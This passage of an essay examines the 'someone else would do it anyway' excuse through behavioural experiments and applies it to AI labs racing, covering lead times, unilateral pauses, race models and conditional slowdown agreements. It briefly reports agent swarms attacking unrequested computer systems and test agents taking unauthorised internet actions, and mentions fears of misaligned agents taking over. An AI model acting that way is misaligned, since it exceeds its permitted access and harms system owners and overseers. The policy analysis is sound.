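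Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, gave participants the excuse, whereas Falk and colleagues left theirs to think of it themselves. They had about 2,400 Germans choose between cheaper, more polluting products and more expensive, cleaner ones, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some participants also read that if they didn't take the flight, "someone else might take it instead". In preliminary results, this raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points, compared with people who read nothing extra. It may also have raised the share choosing an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one, but it had no significant effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand or Germany.

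Other participants read nearly the opposite excuse, that the seat might stay empty and go to waste if they didn't fly. This raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 percentage points. It is hard to explain both effects as responses to good arguments, because one excuse assumes that somebody will take your place and the other assumes that nobody will.

The replacement excuse also did not apply to the real payments. Danzer and Holzmann carried out one choice for a fifth of the participants. Those who had chosen the flight received €25, while choosing the train led to a donation to cut carbon emissions. Nobody else could cancel that donation. Participants may have answered the travel question as they would in life, but if they were thinking about the real payment, the excuse made them more selfish even though it was false.

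In an experiment for a doctoral dissertation, Holzmann (2026) let other consumers replace anyone who held back. Total harm rose, apparently because others did step in, not because people expected them to. Participants then voted on a carbon price. Making people replaceable lowered support for it by five points when the revenue would go into the general state budget. It never raised support, though one might hope that people who can achieve nothing alone would be keener on a rule that binds everyone.

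### How much responsibility observers take away

People who rely on the excuse may also hope that others will accept it. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, offer a formula for how far observers do. In their example, a village builds a ship with the help of one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter had been unable to help, the village would have asked its other carpenters. Suppose there are n of them, and p₁ is the chance that the first would have agreed, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Then:

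- replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The higher the replaceability, the less responsible observers should hold the carpenter who did the work. If each substitute is 75% likely to agree, replaceability is 75% with one substitute, 94% with two and 98% with three. The first substitute should therefore reduce the carpenter's perceived responsibility much more than the rest.

In the first of three experiments, 100 people recruited online rated responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. Half judged craftspeople, and half judged gears that could replace each other in a machine. Ratings fell as the number of substitutes rose, and the first substitute lowered them most. In the model fitted to the ratings of craftspeople, responsibility falls from about 88 for someone with no possible substitute to about 60 for someone certain to have one.

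Another 100 people also saw how busy each substitute was. They gave craftspeople an average rating of 63.3 when the four substitutes were mostly free and 69.5 when the four were mostly busy, so they considered more than the number of substitutes. In the last experiment, with 100 Stanford students, replaceability again lowered the ratings. Not everyone reasons this way. In the first experiment, a model that ignored substitutes best fit the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople.

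So observers hold replaceable people only modestly less responsible. Step 4 of the engineer's reasoning, taken strictly, would put the responsibility of someone certain to have a perfect substitute at zero rather than 60. The participants also weren't dividing a fixed total among the builders, since three irreplaceable craftspeople could each score close to 88.

However, participants were rating responsibility for a good result, and their ratings fell by a similar amount for gears, which can't be blamed for anything. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for harm, but they didn't test it. Observers may be less forgiving when the outcome is bad and the person knew it would be. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

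### A true excuse that does harm

In the charity experiment where groups chose at the same time, every group contained at least two people who took the money, so none of the 120 participants could have saved the donation by acting differently alone. The excuse was true for all of them, but the charity still lost €1,800 in the first round. Falk and colleagues' results show that more people join in when they believe their refusal would be useless, and Bartling and Özdemir's suggest that this depends partly on what others condemn. If Wu and Gerstenberg's discount extends to harm, people who join in can also expect somewhat less blame. These results don't settle whether it is wrong to take part when taking part makes no difference, but they do mean that spreading the excuse can increase harm, even if each person who uses it is right that refusing alone would change nothing.

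None of these experiments studied AI developers or AI agents, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI. The stakes were a few euros, a mouse's life or a small donation, and the participants were mostly anonymous strangers who made one choice or a handful. In the mouse experiment, they collected their money in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew who had killed a mouse. AI engineers are offered far more money and make the choice again every working day, which could make the excuse more tempting. But they also know each other, can talk to each other, and may have to defend their work in public, which could make it less tempting.

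The most important difference is that no participant had reason to think taking part would make the outcome safer. The mice died in the same way whoever took the money. The experiments therefore bear on "my refusal changes nothing", but not on "better me than someone less careful". Falk and colleagues do mention an example of the second argument. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would take over. They suspect that such claims are often excuses, but their experiment couldn't test this. Researchers could test it by letting some participants who took the money also rescue one or two of the mice, then comparing how many they said they would rescue with how many they did.

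## Whether a careful developer should build anyway

An AI model may be much safer if one lab builds it than if another does, and the best defence of building anyway depends on that difference. If the race will continue whatever one lab does, a careful lab in the lead has time to stop and investigate when something looks wrong, because its rivals are still behind. Other labs may copy its precautions, and it can tell governments what the newest models do before anyone else has them. If the careful lab closed, a less careful one would take the lead.

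Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends his company in roughly this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of building AI depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold back a dangerous one, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Under his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its reputation attracts recruits. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

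A defence like this needs to hold when every lab that believes it uses it. The part about setting norms does, because if ten labs compete for recruits by being careful, each gives the others a reason to be more careful still. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, so the size of the effect is hard to know, but it would grow if more labs competed this way. Telling governments about risks would also have more effect if more labs did it.

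However, neither activity requires a lab to be first. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. A lab in second place could still set norms while accelerating the field less. The case for being in front therefore depends mostly on what a lab can do with its lead.

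### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. Recent measurements mostly put the lead over Chinese developers at the low end of that range or below it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of the tasks they can complete, and cited an average of about four months from Epoch AI.

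A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, gives a longer gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model came out on 23 October with a score on Epoch AI's index that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April. That puts it about six months behind, compared with about three on the other measure. Both figures compare released models, and a lab's private lead could be longer or shorter.

Anthropic gave up some of its lead when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what people intend) and the security of its weights. Six weeks is almost half of Raschka's 93 days, or a little under a quarter of six months.

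But Amodei (2026) also thought, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used it to advance alignment. No lab has a lead that long. One that stopped for a year would fall behind an American rival within a few months, and probably behind a Chinese one before the year ended. A lab could use its lead to delay a training run or add a few weeks of testing. To gain a year or two, several labs would have to slow down together, which is what the September essay proposed.

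The lead-time defence is most convincing when a lab already has a lead and spends all of it on safety. Suppose a careful lab could build a dangerous system in 24 months and its nearest rival could build one in 30. If the careful lab spends six extra months on safety and finishes in month 30, the system arrives no sooner than the rival would have built it, provided the lab's progress hasn't sped up the rival.

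Now suppose the lab tries to lengthen its lead by finishing in month 21. The rival also believes that it is the careful one, so it speeds up by three months and would finish in month 27. The lead would still be six months, but dangerous AI would arrive three months sooner. Labs can't all follow the advice to get a lead, even though any lab that has one can spend it on safety.

### Stop unilaterally and raise awareness

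In the autumn of 2026, people who feared AI argued publicly about whether careful labs should give up the race. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposed a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if other countries won't.

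Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks the pause probably won't happen, and that many of the futures that turn out well are ones without it. He wants people to work for the pause while preparing for a fallback, Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies lead the race and agree among themselves to pause.

A global pause needs public concern, well-informed politicians and ways to check compliance, whereas the fallback needs leading companies that care about alignment. Alexander worries that SURA sacrifices the fallback for a slightly better chance at the global pause, and might not even improve that chance. He thinks SURA makes sense only if some combination of these claims is true: alignment is close to hopeless in a race, racing is wrong whatever its consequences, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations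 help to bring about a pause.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most work towards either plan helps both, and moderate versions of SURA would probably help even the fallback, though he isn't sure. He adds that the world as a whole should pursue both plans, but a particular person doesn't have to pursue both.

That matters to a worried researcher who is deciding whether to quit. If all such researchers stay to keep their companies careful, the public hears fewer warnings from people who know the labs well, but if they all leave, the labs lose the people most likely to object from within. So the right choice for one researcher depends partly on how many others are staying.

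Mowshowitz thinks that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's resignation got attention, and within days Amodei called for slower progress. But Amodei gives two other reasons in his essay. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The resignation may also have influenced him or made it easier for him to speak, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

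Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a lab that publicly stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too, but resumes if nobody follows. The lab defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company. It moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. This weakens much of Alexander's case, because the lab keeps its safety-minded staff and risks only a few weeks or months of its lead. But Irving's version depends on the lab being able to tell whether others have followed, and the evidence for that may be ambiguous.

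Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he summarises it, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead and pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They then work on making one system safe, and release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up. He finds the same reasoning in the openly domineering talk of some American technologists: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He reminds Alexander of a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same.

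The plan runs into trouble when two labs each see themselves as safety-minded and the other as careless, because each means to hold back its system until just before the other's release. If lab A expects lab B to release in month 30, A will plan to release in month 29. B expects this and plans for month 28, and so on until neither waits. A pause among the leaders would prevent this, but a lab will join one only with rivals it considers safety-minded. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic distrusted every rival.

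### Surrendering and joining in

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer to Buterin. Alexander says he has always preferred a bargain that benefits everyone, and accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause. But if people try their hardest for a bargain and fail, he doesn't think they should press the better side to surrender.

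He gives four comparisons. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask good citizens to stop voting for them. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't want any country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. And he hates Twitter but stays on it, because if all the honest people left, worse people would dominate it.

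These arguments hold up better than the labs' argument when everyone uses them. If all voters support the party they consider less bad, the country has an ordinary election. If every country fights only when another invades it, there are no wars. Nuclear powers that all wait for the others to disarm will remain in a dangerous stand-off, but keeping a weapon is different from firing it. A lab, however, makes more capable models, which brings the danger nearer and pushes its rivals to hurry. An arms race in which each country keeps building new warheads would be a closer comparison.

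Ben Pace's alternatives are about people who join in something dangerous because others are already doing it. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too? In another, a country hurries to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a worse country is secretly doing the same. Pace's last case describes an AI developer almost directly. A company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one, and because its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

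Pace asks people to answer the Mexican case as a government that has already defeated the cartels, and in that position most would probably arrest both groups. In Alexander's comparisons, nobody can stop the worse side. If no government could have stopped the cartels, the citizens' plan would look less outrageous, though it would still be dangerous. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anybody can stop all the developers at once, and the two men disagree less about what makes an act wrong than their examples suggest.

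### Five labs that each think themselves the safest

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is a forum post sharing the news of Anthropic's delay. One commenter there defended the company's refusal to stop alone. Suppose a lab thinks there is about an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only about a 60% chance if any of its rivals does. On those figures, stopping alone is a bad bet, but a rival could quote the same figures with the names swapped, and the two labs' estimates can't both be right.

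A larger example shows what happens when every lab reasons this way. Suppose five labs, A to E, are equally likely to build powerful AI first. Without the pressure of competition, the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe would be 10% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C, 40% for D and 50% for E. Competition makes them all hurry, so each lab after the first adds 3 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. With all five racing, the average risk rises by 12 points, from 30% to 42%.

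Each lab believes it is A. It thinks the other four have an average risk of 35% and that hurry would add 9 points, making the total 44% without it. It estimates that entering would lower the total by two points, so it enters.

| Lab | Risk if it wins, before adding hurry | Total risk if it alone drops out | Points its presence adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 44% | −2 |
| B | 20% | 41.5% | 0.5 |
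| C | 30% | 39% | 3 |
| D | 40% | 36.5% | 5.5 |
| E | 50% | 34% | 8 |

Only A is right. The others did the same calculation correctly but put themselves in the wrong row. The risk would have been 10% if the other four had stayed out, and zero if all five had.

A lab that knew only that it was one of the five would expect to add three points to the risk by racing. If it thought it was equally likely to be any of the other four, it would need to be more than 68% sure that it was A before it could expect its entry to reduce the risk. All five labs are surer than that, and four of them are wrong. A lab that notices this has a reason to lower its confidence, even if its own evidence looks good.

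### When being safer than average is enough

A defender can reply that a lab doesn't have to be the safest. It only has to be safer than the labs it might beat. Let n be the number of labs racing, including the one deciding, and r the risk if that lab wins. Let R be the average risk among the others, and h the extra risk from hurry that each additional lab brings. The lab's presence makes the outcome safer only if:

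- R − r > n × h

If nobody hurries, h is zero, and any lab safer than the average of the others reduces the risk by joining. B would then be justified as well as A, while C would make no difference. But with five labs and 3 points of hurry each, a lab has to be more than 15 points safer than the others' average. B is only 12.5 points safer, so its joining would slightly increase the risk. The required margin also grows with the number of labs, so a claim to be a bit safer than average might justify joining a race as the second lab but not as the fifth.

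The reply has a better case, though. At most one lab in five can be the safest, but four can be safer than average if the fifth is bad enough. Suppose four labs each have a risk of 20% and the fifth, which will race regardless, has a risk of 90%. With all five racing, the total risk is 46%. If one careful lab drops out, it rises only to 46.5%, but if all four do, it rises to 90%. Here the small effect of each lab's choice hides a large joint benefit, just as it can hide a large joint harm, and the argument for building anyway still holds if every lab that believes it acts on it.

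Most of that benefit comes from the first two careful labs to join. The first reduces the risk from 90% to 58%, and the second reduces it to about 49%. The third and fourth together lower it by only about three more points. So even a truly reckless competitor doesn't justify an unlimited number of careful ones.

SURA would do very well in the first example, where all five labs fear AI and could all stop. It would do badly in the second example if the four careful labs stopped permanently. Irving's version does reasonably well in both, because the four would resume after seeing that the fifth had carried on, though they would lose some of their lead. Real labs match neither example exactly. The heads of four frontier labs have said they favour slowing down, but not every developer agrees.

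A lab's good opinion of itself is poor evidence that it is safer than average, since the least safe lab may have the same opinion. Its opinion of other labs is more useful. If staff at four labs each ranked their own lab first for safety but all ranked the same fifth lab second, the fifth lab would have stronger evidence that it is safe than any of the four could get from ranking itself.

Outside evaluators could provide stronger evidence if every lab gave them the same access. They could run the same tests on unreleased models and compare how often each lab's models misbehaved, how quickly staff noticed, and whether managers delayed a launch because of it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but they can't tell whether it is safer than a lab they haven't examined.

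Decisions that involve a sacrifice are also evidence, though they can be hard to interpret. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice, since the company might have just finished one stage of training and been about to use its computers for the next one anyway. Evaluators inside the company could find out. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily halted reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. Since both companies had the problem and both stopped some training, the episode is weak evidence of which is safer.

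Even good evidence about a careful lab's safety would leave h unknown, and the argument needs both. To estimate h, someone would have to study how rivals responded when the lab moved ahead, by comparing their budgets, release dates and testing times before and after.

### Handing the lead to China or to careless firms

Amodei opposes stopping partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". For a single American lab, this is a weak reason to continue. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would lead, and both are much closer to Anthropic than any Chinese developer seems to be. Suppose four American labs are ahead of China. Each could cite China as its reason to continue, but that reason would hold only for the last one still building, because any three could stop without giving China the lead.

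The argument is stronger when applied to the American labs as a group. They can slow down together only for as long as their joint lead lasts, unless China slows down too. Abu Baker argues that a one-month American slowdown wouldn't lose the lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin one without an international agreement. The claim about the lead seems right, because a month is about a third of Raschka's 93 days and a sixth of the six months on Epoch AI's index. But a year-long American pause would probably use up the whole lead, even on Amodei's figures.

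The American lead might last longer than the current gap in time suggests. The commenter who defended Anthropic thought Chinese companies had started to fall behind partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to train on the output of their models. If Chinese progress depends on American models, it would slow when American progress did. The US government can also restrict China's supply of chips. Amodei favours doing so, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

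Chinese developers can make the same argument about America, and each country's racing will then seem to justify the other's. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, American labs that cite China are describing a problem that the two governments could solve but a lab can't.

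The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes the corresponding argument about less careful companies in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by Mechanize, which he says didn't influence his views. Precautions such as monitoring training more closely or waiting when a situation looks risky require money and time, so a company can take them only if it has some market power and a lead over its competitors. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

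Decker would rather save the lead for later. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, though he accepts that it could do billions of dollars of damage in that time. He says OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 in 2019 now looks silly. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would still be what Decker calls a big mess, not the end of civilisation, so their forecasts may be compatible. But the forecasts lead them to different views about when to start using the lead.

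Saving the lead works only if labs eventually use it, and Decker gives them no clear signal for when to start. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause to solve it would never end. A leading lab would face the same uncertainty and could always decide that the really dangerous model was the next one, or that it had already done enough.

If every careful lab follows Decker's advice, the result depends on whom each wants to stay ahead of. If the leading labs agree on which companies are careless, they share a lead over those companies and can slow down together without losing it. If each lab counts all the others as careless, each has only its own lead of a few months, which it uses up competing with the others.

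### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Another defence of building is that pausing would make later progress more sudden. Chip factories would keep working during a pause, so labs could train far larger models when it ended. Suppose dangerous AI needs 16 times as much computing power as today's largest training runs use, and the supply doubles every year. Without a pause, labs would reach that level in four years, with time to study the models in between. If they paused for two years, they could restart with four times today's computing power and still reach 16 times in the fourth year. The pause would not have delayed dangerous AI, and labs would have lost two years of experience with intermediate models. Dangerous AI would arrive later only if it also required research that the pause had delayed.

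The stored-computing defence is a serious objection to some pauses, but it doesn't help a lab that is deciding whether to stop on its own. If one lab stops buying chips, its rivals can buy them, so very little computing power goes unused. The defence holds only if the chips sit idle, or are at least kept out of training, while the replaceability argument depends on somebody else training on them, so a lab can't use both to justify the same decision.

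If every lab that believes the defence carries on, the labs use the chips as they arrive, but their spending is also a large part of why factories make so many. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving hardware and on an investment boom. A pause would probably end the boom and leave only the improving hardware. In the example, suppose supply then doubled every two years instead of every year. After a two-year pause, labs would have twice today's computing power instead of four times. They would reach 16 times in the fifth year if investment recovered immediately, and in the eighth if it never did. wolajacy means this as a warning against pausing, because wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, but for someone who fears acceleration, the same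 prediction is a reason to pause.

Irving's kind of pause might lead to a larger jump when it ended, because a lab that kept improving its products would keep its customers and could go on ordering chips. It could then move those chips to training. Labs could avoid a sudden jump by limiting how quickly they scaled up after the pause, but each would need to know that the others were doing the same.

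The stored-computing and China defences are strongest against a long pause in one country. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that a global pause was highly unlikely, and asked whether a stop-gap pause would be worse than none if the global one never came. If all the American labs stopped for two years while China's continued, unused chips would pile up in America and the American lead would be gone long before the pause ended. A six-week pause is much less risky. With supply doubling every year, it would store up about 8% more computing power, and the American labs would still have 51 of Raschka's 93 days of lead.

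## Promises to slow down if others do

A lab that fears losing its lead by slowing down alone can promise to slow down once its rivals promise the same. This conditional commitment addresses the replaceability argument because the lab has to slow down only when the developers who would otherwise take over its work have committed to slowing down too.

A lab that carries on only because others will has no reason to reject an agreement for all of them to slow down. If it refuses, it must have another reason. It may expect the others to cheat or think the agreement leaves out a dangerous rival, and better terms could address either worry, but no terms would change its mind if it simply prefers to go fast.

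### A contract that waits for enough signatures

The simplest model is an assurance contract. The signers promise to do something, but none of them has to do it until a set number have signed. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if the pledges reach a target.

In a field of ten labs, nine could leave, and each of the nine does safety work as valuable as a five-month delay. If one leaves alone, the world is 3.9 months worse off, so each stays. They could instead be offered a contract under which all nine leave as soon as all nine have signed. If another lab refuses, signing does no harm, because the contract never takes effect. If the other eight have signed, the last signature makes the world 41.4 months better off. Each lab can therefore decide to sign without guessing what the others will do.

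The contract has to require the right number of signatures. If it took effect at six and only six labs signed, they would leave the world 15.6 months worse off.

A contract can even help the labs that valued their own place at the frontier at 60 months of delay. Those labs stayed because each could keep its place whatever the others did. If the contract takes effect only when all nine labs sign, a lab that refuses keeps its place, worth 60 months of delay to it, but no other lab leaves. If it signs along with the others, it loses its place but gets 86.4 months of delay, which it prefers.

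With a threshold of eight, none of them would have a reason to sign. If eight others had signed, the ninth could keep its place, worth 60, and also benefit from the 38.4 months of delay they provided, for a total of 98.4. If only seven others had signed, it would gain the 38.4 months of delay by signing but lose the place worth 60.

Requiring every signature gives every lab a veto, however, so a single mistaken refusal is enough to defeat the contract.

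### What the terms have to settle

An agreement has to include every developer who could make up most of the withdrawn work before the slowdown ends, so a longer slowdown may have to include more developers. The leading American labs could slow down for a month by themselves, but for a year they would probably need China's developers to join. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

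The labs also have to agree on what slowing down means. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. A lab under such a limit would be tempted to relabel capabilities research as something else. Counting everything a lab does as capabilities work would prevent that but would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt narrowly defined safety and product work, and when in doubt they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds AI up. They would consider dropping the exemptions if these proved too hard to judge.

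Someone then has to check whether labs have slowed down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company. The division of computing power would be the most direct evidence of a slowdown, because a lab that publishes nothing for months could still be training its largest model yet.

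The slowdown could start once enough labs have signed the agreement, or later, when a model reaches some dangerous level on a test. Labs may find a later start easier to accept because they give up nothing at first, and safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the slowdown began. But the tests might miss the danger. The slowdown could end on a fixed date or at a research milestone. A date is easy to verify, but the safety research may not be finished by then. A milestone fits the purpose better, though labs eager to resume will be inclined to think they have reached it.

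A lab that values its place at 60 months would gain by breaking its promise and returning to the field if the other eight stayed out, because it would lose only 48 months of delay. But if the contract releases every lab as soon as one breaks it, the others would return too, since each also values its place more than the delay it would lose by returning. The lab that cheated would then have its place but no delay, a total of 60 instead of the 86.4 it had before. So the labs could enforce the agreement themselves, provided they noticed a breach quickly. If they noticed it only after a year, the cheat would have had a year's head start. They would also need to avoid false alarms, because a mistaken accusation would restart the race as a real breach would.

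### From February to September 2026

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause alone. Under the new policy, if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and saw a catastrophic risk, it would delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead.

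This rule depends on where rivals are, not on what they promise. With a two-month lead, Anthropic might wait two months. If it were level with OpenAI, the rule would require no delay, however dangerous the next model looked. If every lab adopted the rule, the leader would wait until the next lab caught up, and then neither would have to wait, so together they would gain no more time than the leader's original lead. A promise to wait as long as the others waited would not have this limit.

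In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

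The signatories asked for the means to make an agreement, but none of them promised to slow down. The statement may still have helped, because labs in an assurance game, where each prefers restraint if it expects the others to show it too, need to know what their rivals want. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, warned that coordination would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

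The heads of the labs went slightly further on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time. By Berkowitz's account, Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the four rivals said how much slower the pace should be or what he would do if another carried on, and an agreement would consist mostly of such details.

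Berkowitz also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their calls for a slowdown would be either an attempt to get rules written in their own favour or an election-season stunt. This is a fair test for steps a lab could reasonably take alone, but not for every kind of slowdown, because a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to do it alone.

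OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had significantly weakened its competitive position. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside body to verify the pause.

Agreeing on joint steps was harder. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to slow AI down at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

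### What Anthropic does without waiting

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only the first step on its own. That step doesn't slow anything down, but the later ones depend on it because nobody will rely on a rival's promise without a way to check it.

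The November sequel added a promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei proposed a law that would require every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency make the wait much longer. Anthropic's own wait is an experiment, and he said it might get longer.

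The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure on labs. It also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. The company said that delaying the training of its next model had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

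Olle Häggström, who thinks the labs should stop whether or not others do, considers all this hopelessly little. In September he compared the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. If there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, a 14-day wait for each would give the world 84 more days.

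Even that may be too generous. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has modelled the same measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's median estimates of how long each would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
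| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Häggström's figure is higher partly because he assumes that all progress stops during the wait, but researchers can keep working with the previous model. The estimates are very uncertain and depend on the waits continuing throughout the period of rapid progress.

The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Both claims could be right, since a delay can make a company lose considerable ground to its competitors without making AI arrive much later.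 But such a delay would be a bad deal for everybody, which is a good reason for an agreement to cover research as well as training runs.

Lifland views the 14 days more favourably than Häggström does. He calls the effect non-negligible and thinks it is useful for a lab to practise this kind of slowdown. Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. Häggström argues that if you are on track to destroy the world, you should unconditionally take any chance of delaying it.

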